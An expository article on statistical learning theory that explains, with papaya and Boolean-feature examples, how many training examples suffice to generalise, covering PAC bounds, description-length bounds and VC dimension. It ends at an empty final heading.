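# Model complexity and the amount of data needed to generalise

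## What it means for a learner to have enough data

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. For instance, a program can use thousands of photographs that people have labelled to find a rule for labelling any photograph. Statistical learning theory studies how many examples such a program needs. Its classical answer, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, is that the number grows with the complexity of the set of rules the program chooses from. The richer the set, the more examples the program needs before success on them is good evidence of success on new ones. Today's neural networks choose from extremely rich sets of rules, yet they often predict well after training on far fewer examples than this argument requires. Researchers disagree about why, and part of the disagreement is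 over what "complexity" should mean.

### Rules and their errors

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic terms through the problem of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. Each papaya that the learner has measured and tasted is an *example*, which consists of an input (the two measurements) and its correct label (tasty or not). The examples available for learning form the *training set*. A *hypothesis* is any rule that maps inputs to predictions, such as "tasty if the colour lies between these two limits and the softness between those two". This rule corresponds to a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness, and its four limits are its *parameters*, the numbers that the learner has to set. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses the learner could return, here all such rectangles,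 and the learner's designer has to choose it before seeing the data. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights on the connections between units, and the class contains every function that some setting of the weights produces.

A hypothesis's *training error* is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the share of new examples from the same source that it is expected to get wrong, which we can't count directly because we haven't seen most of those examples. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. A hypothesis *overfits* when it does well on the training set and much worse on new examples, and *underfits* when it does badly on both.

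The meaning of "overfitting" varies, though. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory of neural networks, uses it to mean only that a rule fits the data more closely than one should expect, which does not imply that the rule predicts poorly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the word *interpolation* when a rule fits every training example exactly, however well or badly it predicts new ones.

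The phrase "from the same source" refers to the theory's assumption that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not have to know. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Because of it, "reliable" in this theory means only having low error, with high probability, on new cases from the same source. A reliable papaya rule may fail on fruit from another island, or if a seller learns the rule and starts dyeing green papayas brown.

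### A rule that memorises

Suppose the newcomer's rule is a lookup table that lists every papaya tasted so far with its label. It returns the recorded label for a papaya on the list and "not tasty" for any other, so its training error is always zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out its true error for an island where half of all papayas are tasty and the measurements vary continuously, so that no two papayas match exactly. The table answers "not tasty" for every new papaya and is wrong half the time, however many papayas the newcomer has tasted.

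So zero training error does not by itself show that a learner will generalise. Even a sensible learner could end up making the same predictions as the table. The textbook shows that a polynomial of high enough degree, with a cut-off at zero, makes exactly those predictions, and a learner that searches all polynomials for a perfect fit may well return that polynomial.

Another learner returns the smallest rectangle enclosing all the tasty papayas in the training set. If some rectangle really does separate tasty papayas from the rest, this learner also ends with zero training error, but here one can say how many examples are enough. Its rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its only mistakes are tasty papayas in the border between the two. Suppose a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle is wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of all papayas. If the training set contains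 a papaya from every strip, the learned rectangle misses at most a share ε of all papayas. The chance that *m* papayas all avoid a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*/4), so the chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is at most 4e^(−ε*m*/4). This bound falls to δ or below once *m* reaches 4 ln(4/δ)/ε, which means 351 papayas for ε = δ = 0.05.

### Error, confidence and the number of examples

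In that formula, the accuracy parameter ε controls how wrong the learned hypothesis may be, and the confidence parameter δ controls how often the procedure may miss that standard because the training set was unlucky. Neither can be zero. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a newcomer who tries three will find all three bad about 2.7% of the time, may conclude that papayas are never good, and will then be wrong about 70% of them. Tasting more papayas makes such bad luck rarer but never impossible, so δ must be above zero. Even a typical sample is finite and leaves out some fine detail of the distribution it came from, so ε must be above zero too.

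The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the number of examples that suffices, whatever distribution they come from, for the learned hypothesis to have a true error within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The target depends on what one assumes. In the *realisable* setting, some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, as with the rectangles above, so the target is zero. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, or the true boundary may be a curve that no rectangle matches. The target is then the lowest true error that any hypothesis in the class achieves, so a learner can reach it and still have a high error if every hypothesis in the class does.

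This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" and comes from Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant required an error of at most 1/*h* with probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, using a single number *h* for both, and noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible amount of computing time, which is a separate condition because a problem can need few examples and still take impractically long to solve.

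### One rule fixed in advance

The simplest case involves no learning. An islander hands the newcomer a rule before the newcomer has tasted anything, and the newcomer wants to know how good it is. Each papaya tasted is then like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the rule's true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed share of mistakes can stray: over *m* examples, the chance that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives

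*m* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05 the answer is 738 examples. Because *m* grows with the square of 1/ε, estimating the error to within 0.01 with the same δ takes 18,445 examples. Reducing δ has a much smaller effect: cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1%, with ε back at 0.05, only raises the number from 738 to 1,521.

The formula has no term for the rule itself, so 738 papayas would test the islander's rule equally well whether it was one line long or filled a book. Complexity matters only when someone uses the data to choose the rule.

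The lookup table shows how badly the calculation then goes wrong. If we fill it with 738 papayas, the formula would put its true error below 5% with 95% confidence, but its true error is 50%. Hoeffding's inequality requires the chance of a mistake on each example to equal the true error. The table has no chance of a mistake on those 738 examples because its entries were copied from them.

Milder forms of selection can also make training error misleading. If a thousand islanders each label ten papayas by tossing a coin, any one of them has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If the newcomer picks out a perfect scorer as an expert, that islander's true error is still one half. The classical remedy is to require enough examples that training error is close to true error for every hypothesis in the class at once, including whichever one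 the learner picks. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

A simpler way to check a rule after learning is to set aside 738 papayas, learn from the others, and test the rule on the ones set aside. The learner chose the rule without using those papayas, so the calculation for a rule fixed in advance still holds, however the learner found it. This test measures whether learning worked but doesn't predict how many examples learning will take. It also becomes less reliable as more rules are tested on the same papayas. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes someone who draws rules at random from all those that fit the training data until one passes the held-out test. That rule does no better than chance on inputs outside the training and test sets.

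### Why some preference is unavoidable

Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty. There are 19 inputs, numbered 0 to 18, and each has a label that is also a number from 0 to 18. The learner observes that input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. Most people would guess that input 0 has label 0, but 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the three observations. For each possible label of input 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions assign it, so a learner with no preference among them has no grounds for predicting one label over another.

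Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that any two learners have the same error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible targets. This holds even when one learner picks the method that did best on held-out data and the other picks the method that did worst.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version in terms of sample size. For any learner for two-label problems, and any number of examples *m* smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a source on which some hypothesis makes no errors but the learner has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof uses 2*m* equally likely inputs, of which the learner sees at most half. For any unseen input, the possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only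 on that input. Both produce the same training set, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of the 2*m* inputs, so some labelling must be at least that bad for it. Hirata (2026) has since checked the proof by computer in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

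The theorem rules out only a learner that works on every source. For any source that defeats one learner, another does well because its class happens to contain the right hypothesis. Every successful learner therefore brings an *inductive bias* to the data. This may be a restriction, as when the designer admits only rectangles, or a preference for some hypotheses over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, favours preferences and gives the example of a learner that admits polynomials of very high degree but penalises the higher terms more heavily, so that it uses them only when they are needed to fit the data.

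A good fit is evidence for a bias only if the bias was chosen before seeing the data. In the 19-number example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* is a straight line, and there are only 361 straight lines (in arithmetic that keeps just the remainder after division by 19). Adding the product (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) gives a cubic that fits just as well, because the product is zero at all three observed inputs, but this cubic gives input 0 the label 9. The class of all cubics has 130,321 members, far too many for three observations to distinguish. However, exactly 361 cubics share this one's two leading terms, and they form a class as small as the class of lines. The fit of this smaller class is not evidence for it, because the class was built around a function already known to fit. If its designer had chosen it before seeing the observations, it would have had the same formal standing as the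 lines. Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that past experience cannot ultimately justify a choice of bias, since learning from earlier problems which bias to use is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it.

### Where the complexity lies

Suppose a learner can choose from all 130,321 cubics, sees the three observations, and returns *f*(*x*) = *x*. Is its model complex or simple?

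If complexity is a property of the hypothesis class, the model is complex. Exactly 19 of the cubics fit the three observations, and they give 19 different answers for input 0, so a perfect fit within this class is no evidence about that input. The classical theory measures complexity this way, by the number of hypotheses or, for infinite classes, by measures such as the VC dimension. These measures do not depend on how complicated the individual hypotheses are. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical guarantees apply unchanged to a small class made up entirely of complicated hypotheses.

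If complexity is a property of the hypothesis that the learner returned, the model is about as simple as a function can be. Complexity is then measured by something like description length, the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down. Wilson relies on guarantees in which the complexity penalty for a network with a huge number of parameters depends only on the size of its compressed file. The code, like the hypothesis class, has to be fixed before the data arrive, because any hypothesis can have a short description if the code is chosen afterwards. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity of a single hypothesis can explain good prediction, because that simplicity changes with the code.

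Complexity may also be a property of the training procedure, in which case whether the data are enough depends on how the learner chooses among the 19 cubics that fit. If it always returns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits, it behaves on data from a straight line much like a learner that admits only lines, although its nominal class is 361 times larger. If it picks at random, its predictions for new points are guesses. Procedures also differ in which members of the class they can reach, so the effective class may be much smaller than the nominal one. A designer can specify the tie-breaking rule for polynomials, but in a neural network the rule is mostly a by-product of how training adjusts the weights, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

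## Why a larger set of candidate rules needs more examples

The classical theory measures the complexity of the hypothesis class, and its basic argument relies on counting hypotheses. A class with many hypotheses is likely to contain some that fit the training set by luck. Similarly, if a thousand people each label ten papayas by tossing a coin, at least one of them will probably label all ten correctly. More examples make a lucky fit less likely, so the task is to find how many are needed to make it sufficiently unlikely across the whole class.

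### Counting the hypotheses that could mislead

In the realisable setting with a finite class of |H| hypotheses, the learner returns a hypothesis with zero training error. A hypothesis is *bad* if its true error is above ε. The learner can return a bad hypothesis only if at least one bad hypothesis gets every training example right.

A bad hypothesis gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all *m* right with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact that mathematicians call the *union bound*. The class contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most |H|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be δ or less and solving for *m* gives

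*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose each input has 20 yes/no features, such as whether a papaya is yellow, soft or bruised. A *conjunction* is a rule that requires particular answers for some features and ignores the others, for example "tasty if yellow and not bruised". For each feature, a conjunction can require yes, require no, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 500 examples.

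So few examples are enough for this many rules because each new example rules out, on average, at least 5% of the bad ones that have fitted so far. Even if all 3.5 billion were bad, the expected number that still fit would be at most 20.6 million after 100 examples, about 720 after 300 and 0.025 after 500. The sufficient number of examples therefore grows with the logarithm of the class size. Doubling the class adds only ln 2/ε, or about 14 examples here.

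The class of all Boolean functions on the same 20 features contains every possible labelling of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, so it has 2^1,048,576 members. For this class the formula gives 14,536,410 examples, almost fourteen times the number of possible inputs. Gogate calculates the same figure in the lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*.

The figure of 14.5 million examples is within a factor of two of what a learner could need if it fits every example and errs everywhere else. Looking up each input once would reveal the whole function after 1,048,576 labels, but the learner's examples arrive at random, with repeats. If all inputs were equally likely, it would take about 3.1 million draws before the unseen inputs made up only 5% of the total. If instead one input accounts for 86% of draws and the rest are all equally rare, then even 7.7 million draws leave about 5% of the probability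 on inputs that the learner has never seen. With this class, the learner has to see nearly everything, because a function that fits the seen inputs can do anything on the others, and a guarantee that needs this many examples would also cover a lookup table.

### Uniform convergence

In the agnostic setting there may be no hypothesis with zero training error. The learner instead picks the one with the lowest training error, and needs training error to be a fair guide to true error. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2*m*ε²). Adding up these chances over the class gives 2|H|e^(−2*m*ε²), and setting the total equal to δ gives

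*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

This is the formula that gave 738 papayas for the islander's rule, with ln|H| added. At this sample size, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. A class has the *uniform convergence* property if, for every ε and δ, some finite sample size guarantees this for all sources. It is called *uniform* because the same sample size works for every hypothesis and every source. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) describes the property as a uniform version of the law of large numbers. The derivation above shows that every finite class has it. Some infinite classes do too, and the VC dimension determines which.

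For the conjunctions, uniform convergence requires 5,133 examples, about ten times the realisable figure. The difference comes from the 1/ε² factor. In the realisable setting, a single mistake is enough to rule out a hypothesis. In the agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, so the learner may have to distinguish an error of 25% from one of 30% by comparing two observed frequencies. The random fluctuations in those frequencies shrink only in proportion to 1/√*m*. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, notes that the fluctuations are largest for hypotheses that err about half the time, and gives an intermediate bound that tightens as the training error approaches zero.

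With 5,133 examples, every training error is within 0.05 of the true error, but the learned hypothesis may still be more than 0.05 worse than the best in the class. The best hypothesis's training error may be too high while another's is too low, and the two discrepancies add up. *Understanding Machine Learning* therefore halves the tolerance to ε/2, which quadruples the number of examples needed, to 20,529.

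| Hypotheses on 20 yes/no features | Size of class | Examples, realisable | Examples for uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions that use at most two features | 801 | 194 | 2,075 |
| All conjunctions | 3.5 billion | 500 | 5,133 |
| All Boolean functions | 2^1,048,576 | 14,536,410 | about 145 million |

### Replacing the count with description length

The derivation divides the allowance for failure, δ, into |H| equal shares, which would be zero if there were infinitely many hypotheses. But the shares need not be equal. Suppose the designer assigns each hypothesis *h* a weight *w*(*h*) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and gives it the share *w*(*h*)δ. The number of examples needed then depends on the hypothesis. By the same calculation, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis *h* that fits all *m* examples has true error at most ε if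 *m* is at least (ln(1/*w*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A code is a convenient source of weights. Write each hypothesis as a string of bits, and give a hypothesis of *b* bits the weight 2^(−*b*). Its requirement becomes

*m* ≥ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

so each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as the code is *prefix-free*, which means that no hypothesis's string is the beginning of another's. This fact is *Kraft's inequality*, and *Understanding Machine Learning* proves it with a coin. Toss a fair coin, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stop as soon as the tosses spell out some hypothesis's string. A particular string of *b* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*b*). Since no string begins another, each run of tosses can end at only one string, so these are the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes and cannot add up to more than 1.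 Infinitely many hypotheses can therefore divide the allowance between them, because the long ones take tiny shares. If the code could use every string of bits, the 2^*b* strings of length *b* would exhaust the whole allowance at every length.

One possible code for the conjunctions uses a 1 to mark each feature, five bits to identify it and one bit to give the required answer, then a 0 to end the list. A rule with *k* features therefore takes 7*k* + 1 bits. "Tasty if yellow and not bruised" takes 15 bits and needs 268 examples, compared with 500 when all conjunctions count equally. A rule that uses all 20 features takes 141 bits and needs 2,015 examples. The code reduces the number of examples needed for short rules and increases it for long ones.

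Adding one more bit at the front, 0 for a conjunction in this code and 1 for a complete table of labels for all 1,048,576 inputs, lets the learner return any Boolean function. This is the class for which counting gave 14.5 million examples. Yet if the papaya rule, now 16 bits long, fits the data and the learner returns it, 282 examples are enough, because the guarantee now depends on the length of the returned hypothesis rather than the size of the class. However, the designer can no longer say in advance how much data to collect, because that depends on which hypothesis turns out to fit. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider this a serious drawback.

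The same weighting works for hypotheses that make some training mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis has a true error of at most its training error plus √((*b* ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2*m*)).

### Letting hypotheses grow with the data

The description-length bound also shows how long a hypothesis can be and still have the guarantee for a given amount of data. With ε = δ = 0.05, a hypothesis that fits all *m* examples has the guarantee if it is no longer than about 0.072*m* − 4 bits. A lookup table for 20 features needs 21 bits for each example, 20 for the input and one for the label, so it is too long for any *m*. A hypothesis whose length grows more slowly than *m* meets the limit once *m* is large enough.

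Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, turned this into a general method for building learners by proving that a fast procedure for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any set of observations gives a learner in Valiant's sense. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give a version in which the hypothesis may have up to (*ns*)^α*m*^β bits, where *n* is the number of features, *s* is the length of the shortest description of the true rule, *m* is the number of examples, and α and β are constants with β below 1. The number of examples needed then grows as ((*ns*)^α/ε)^(1/(1 − β)), where ε is the allowed error. The exponent 1/(1 − β) is 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1 and the hypothesis may grow almost in proportion to the data.

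The hypothesis need not be the shortest, which matters because finding the shortest one is often computationally infeasible. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the true conjunction uses only five. If all conjunctions count equally, the formula gives 219,783 examples. Kearns and Vazirani describe a learner that first discards every requirement that some positive example violates. It then repeatedly picks the remaining requirement that rules out the most remaining negative examples, until every negative example is ruled out. The result has at most about 5 ln *m* requirements. The set of conjunctions this learner might return grows with *m*, but slowly enough that about 9,200 examples suffice.

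Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. They showed that a learnable class has a learner that compresses in this sense if its hypotheses can always be patched with a list of exceptions. The length of that learner's hypotheses depended on δ, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

*Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik sets out in the 1991 paper, lets the class grow rather than the single hypothesis. The designer arranges classes in a nested sequence, each containing the one before. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error in each class, and returns the one with the smallest sum of training error and a margin for the size of its class. Moving to a larger class lowers the training error but widens the margin. Vapnik computes the margin from the VC dimension, but for finite classes the number of hypotheses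 is enough. A class with |H| members and weight *w* has the margin √((ln|H| + ln(1/*w*) + ln(2/δ))/(2*m*)).

For example, the small class could be the 801 conjunctions with at most two features and the large class all 3.5 billion, with a weight of one half each and δ = 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the margins are 0.074 for the small class and 0.115 for the large one, so the learner moves to a longer conjunction only if that lowers the training error by more than 4 percentage points. This threshold falls to 1.3 points with 10,000 examples and 0.4 points with 100,000. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, describe the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data.

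Vapnik also reports a practical test on digits from US mail, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. A neural network trained only to reduce its training error got 5.1% of the test images wrong. Adding a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced this to 4.1%. Vapnik interprets the penalty as a nested sequence of classes. The difference is about 20 images, which is modest evidence for limiting capacity. The experiment did not test the numbers in the bound.

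### The premises

The argument has three premises:

- The examples are independent draws from the same source that will supply the new cases.
- The designer fixes the class, or the code, before seeing the data.
- The guarantee must hold for every hypothesis at once.

We can multiply the probabilities to get (1 − ε)^*m* because the examples are independent. If 500 photographs show only 50 scenes, with ten near-identical shots of each, a bad hypothesis has closer to 50 chances of making a mistake than 500, and a calculation with *m* = 500 overstates the evidence. Drawing every example from the same source matters less. In an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, each example may come from a different source, as long as the draws are independent, and the limit is still |H|e^(−ε*m*). The true error is then the average over those sources, so the hypothesis can still do badly on any one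 of them. If half the papayas come from each of two islands, an average error of 5% could mean 10% on one and none on the other.

A designer who builds a class around a hypothesis already known to fit, as with the 361 cubics in the 19-number example, gets no valid guarantee from it. It is easy to make a milder form of this mistake by trying five classes and quoting the bound for the one that fits best, as if the other four had not been searched. The correct bound gives each class a fifth of the allowance δ, which requires about 32 extra examples at ε = 0.05. The class may depend on the number of examples, as it does for Kearns and Vazirani's learner, but not on their contents.

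Even with the class fixed, the guarantee is about the learning procedure. At most 5% of possible training sets will mislead the learner, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out that it takes a further step of reasoning to conclude anything about the particular hypothesis learned from one training set.

The bound's most cautious premise is that it must cover every hypothesis at once. It allows for any hypothesis that happens to fit the examples but generalises badly, even one that a particular learner would never choose, so a learner that avoids such hypotheses may need far fewer examples. The premise is hardest to justify for large neural networks, which can fit even random labels.

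### A sufficient number, and no claim about the truth

The counting formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but the necessary number may be much smaller. One reason is that the union bound adds up the probabilities that each bad rule fits the examples by luck, as though no two could do so on the same sample. If a computer stores each of the four limits of the papaya rectangle in 64 bits, there are at most 2^256 rectangles, and the formula gives 3,609 examples, whereas the direct argument about strips along the border needed 351. Rectangles that differ only in the last digit of one limit almost always fit or fail together, but the union bound still adds their probabilities separately. Finding the minimum amount of data a learner needs requires a different measure, the VC dimension.

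The bound also gives no reason to believe that the true rule is simple. Suppose a 15-bit conjunction and a 141-bit conjunction both fit 2,015 examples perfectly. The guaranteed limit on the true error is 0.7% for the short one and 5% for the long one. These are upper limits, so the long rule may still be more accurate, and a different code could have given it the lower limit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) says that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues is sound but does not show that one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) likewise accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Occam's razor, because the bound concerns how well a rule will go on predicting rather than which theory is true.

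John Norton argues that preferring simple hypotheses works only when the chosen ordering matches the facts of the domain, so "simplicity" stands in for those facts. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can be a good strategy even if the truth is complex, because the guarantee depends on it. The two positions are more compatible than they look. Norton is right that whether the learner reaches a low error depends on the domain, but preferring simple rules protects the learner from being fooled by a lucky fit in any domain. If no short rule suits the domain, the learner will be able to see that the short rules have high training errors.

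## VC dimension and the least amount of data that can suffice

The counting argument fails for the class of all papaya rectangles. Their limits can be any real numbers, so the class is infinite and so is ln|H|, even though 351 examples are enough. Most of these rectangles differ only in where they place a border between the same papayas. They can label any given training set in only a limited number of ways, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theory on counting these labellings.

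### Shattering

A hypothesis class *shatters* a set of *d* points if its hypotheses can produce all 2^*d* possible yes-or-no labellings of those points. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. To prove that the VC dimension is *d*, one shows that the class shatters at least one set of *d* points and no set of *d* + 1 points.

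The class of threshold rules, "tasty if the softness is at least *t*", has VC dimension 1. These rules can label a single papaya either way, but they can't label the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. Intervals ("tasty if the softness lies between *s* and *t*") have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

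Axis-aligned rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, since each side of the rectangle can be moved to include or exclude the point nearest to it. They can't shatter any set of five points. A rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the set also contains the rest, so no rectangle can accept those extreme points and reject the others. The VC dimension is therefore 4.

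A *half-space* rule compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. With two inputs, its boundary is a straight line, and it answers yes on one side. Such lines shatter any three points that don't lie on one line, but they cannot shatter any set of four. If one of the four lies within the triangle that the others form, no line separates it from the other three. Otherwise the points form a convex quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

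Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, list VC dimensions of *n* + 1 for half-spaces over *n* inputs and 2*n* for boxes with *n* pairs of limits. They also show that conjunctions over *n* yes/no features have a VC dimension of at least *n*. With 20 features, for example, conjunctions can shatter a set of 20 papayas that each lack a different feature and have the other 19. A conjunction can accept any group of these papayas and reject the rest by requiring only the features that the rest lack. Shattering *d* points takes at least 2^*d* hypotheses, so the 3.5 billion conjunctions over 20 features can't shatter more than 31 points.

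For thresholds, intervals, rectangles and half-spaces, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but a class with one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. An example is the class of rules "yes if sin(*ωx*) is positive", where *ω* is the only parameter. To get the labels yes, no, yes for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, we can set *ω* = 101π, since the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. The same method gives any labels for any number of inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, by writing the labels into the decimal digits of *ω*/π, with a 1 for every "no", a 0 for every "yes" and an extra 1 as the last digit. A real number can encode unlimited information, but if a computer stores *ω* in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 members and its VC dimension is at most 64.

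A class can also have many parameters but a low VC dimension. If we write the threshold *t* as the sum of a thousand parameters, the class still has VC dimension 1. The VC dimension of decision trees and neural networks does grow with their size, but not always in proportion.

### From labellings to a sample size

The *growth function* of a class, G(*m*), is the largest number of different labellings the class can produce on *m* points. For *m* up to the VC dimension *d*, it equals 2^*m*. Beyond that, the *Sauer–Shelah lemma* limits it to the number of ways of choosing at most *d* of the *m* points, which grows only like *m*^*d*. There are about 10^30 possible labellings of 100 papayas, and rectangles produce at most 4,087,976 of them.

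The proof uses the fact that any collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, counting the empty subset. To prove this by induction, remove one point *x*. Let A be the set of different labellings that remain on the other points, and B the set of those that occurred with both labels for *x*. The original collection has |A| + |B| members. By induction, A shatters at least |A| subsets and B at least |B|. The original collection shatters all of A's subsets, and also each of B's subsets with *x* added, for a total of at least |A| + |B|. A class of VC dimension *d* shatters no subset with more than *d* points, so it can't have more labellings of the points than the points have subsets of size *d* or less.

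G(*m*) cannot simply replace |H| in the counting formula, because the formula applies only when the hypotheses are fixed before the sample is drawn, and the list of labellings depends on the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of the same size, the *ghost sample*, which nobody has to collect. In the realisable setting the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose some hypothesis with true error above ε fits the whole training set. If *m* is at least 8/ε, it makes at least ε*m*/2 mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least one half. The chance of being misled is therefore at most twice the chance that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the training set and at least ε*m*/2 on the ghost sample.
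2. Pool the two samples. Only the labellings of these 2*m* points now matter, and there are at most G(2*m*) of them.
3. All the examples are independent draws from one source, so we can deal the pooled examples into the two samples at random. If a labelling makes *k* mistakes in the pool, the chance that all of them land in the ghost sample is at most 2^(−*k*).
4. Adding up over the labellings, the chance of being misled is at most 2G(2*m*)2^(−ε*m*/2).

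For rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05, this bound falls below δ at 1,937 examples, however precisely the computer stores the rectangle's limits. If the VC dimension is infinite, G(2*m*) is 4^*m*, which grows faster than the other factor shrinks, so the argument gives no guarantee for any amount of data.

For a class of VC dimension *d*, the resulting sample size is of order (*d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. "Of order" here means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the class, ε or δ. In the agnostic setting, the same method gives a similar formula with ε² in the denominator. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount how later work removed the factor ln(1/ε) there, to leave

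*m* of order (*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The improvement comes from *chaining*, a technique that handles the near-duplicates the union bound counts separately. It approximates each hypothesis by a series of ever closer representatives. Two hypotheses that disagree on few inputs have nearly the same training error, so the union bound only has to allow for small differences between successive representatives. Haussler showed that, for some constant C, (C/ε)^*d* representatives are enough for every hypothesis to have one that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of the inputs, however many inputs there are.

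For yes/no labels, a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For hypotheses that output real numbers, the *fat-shattering dimension* replaces the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can put its outputs at least γ/2 above or below given levels, in every combination. Alon and colleagues proved that the formula above holds with this dimension as *d*, for estimates accurate to within γ + ε.

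### How few examples can be enough

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, every learner needs at least (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples on some source. Their proof constructs such a source from *d* inputs that the class shatters. One input has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other *d* − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. When ε is small, most draws repeat the common input and give no information about the rare ones.

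Because the class shatters these inputs, any labelling of the rare ones could be the true one, so the averaging argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them. If the training set contains at most half of the rare inputs, the learner errs on at least a quarter of them, averaged over the possible labellings, so its average error is at least 2ε. If it gets the common input right, its error can't exceed 8ε. For the average to be at least 2ε under that limit, the error must be above ε more than one time in seven.

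With (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of only (*d* − 1)/4 draws hit rare inputs. The training set has a more than 7% chance of missing at least half of the rare inputs. Multiplying by one seventh gives a failure probability above 1% for at least one of the possible truths. The argument holds for learners with unlimited computing power and for learners that return hypotheses from outside the class.

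Half-spaces over 10,000 inputs have VC dimension 10,001, so for ε = 0.05 the formula gives 6,250 examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to find the best constant. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved their constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the number to about 16,700.

For small classes the term in δ matters more. Suppose the source produces only two inputs, and the rarer one has a probability just above 5%. One rectangle accepts both inputs and another accepts only the common one. If the rare input is missing from the training set, a deterministic learner returns the same answer whichever rectangle is correct, so it is wrong for one of them. With 58 examples the rare input is missing 5.1% of the time, so for ε = δ = 0.05 such a learner needs at least 59. The least number of examples for rectangles therefore lies between 59 and 351.

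In the agnostic setting, the hard source uses noisy labels instead of rare inputs. It makes *d* shattered inputs equally likely and labels each by a coin toss slightly biased towards one label or the other. Finding the direction of a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and the learner has to do this for most of the *d* inputs, so it needs on the order of *d*/ε² examples.

### A worst case over sources

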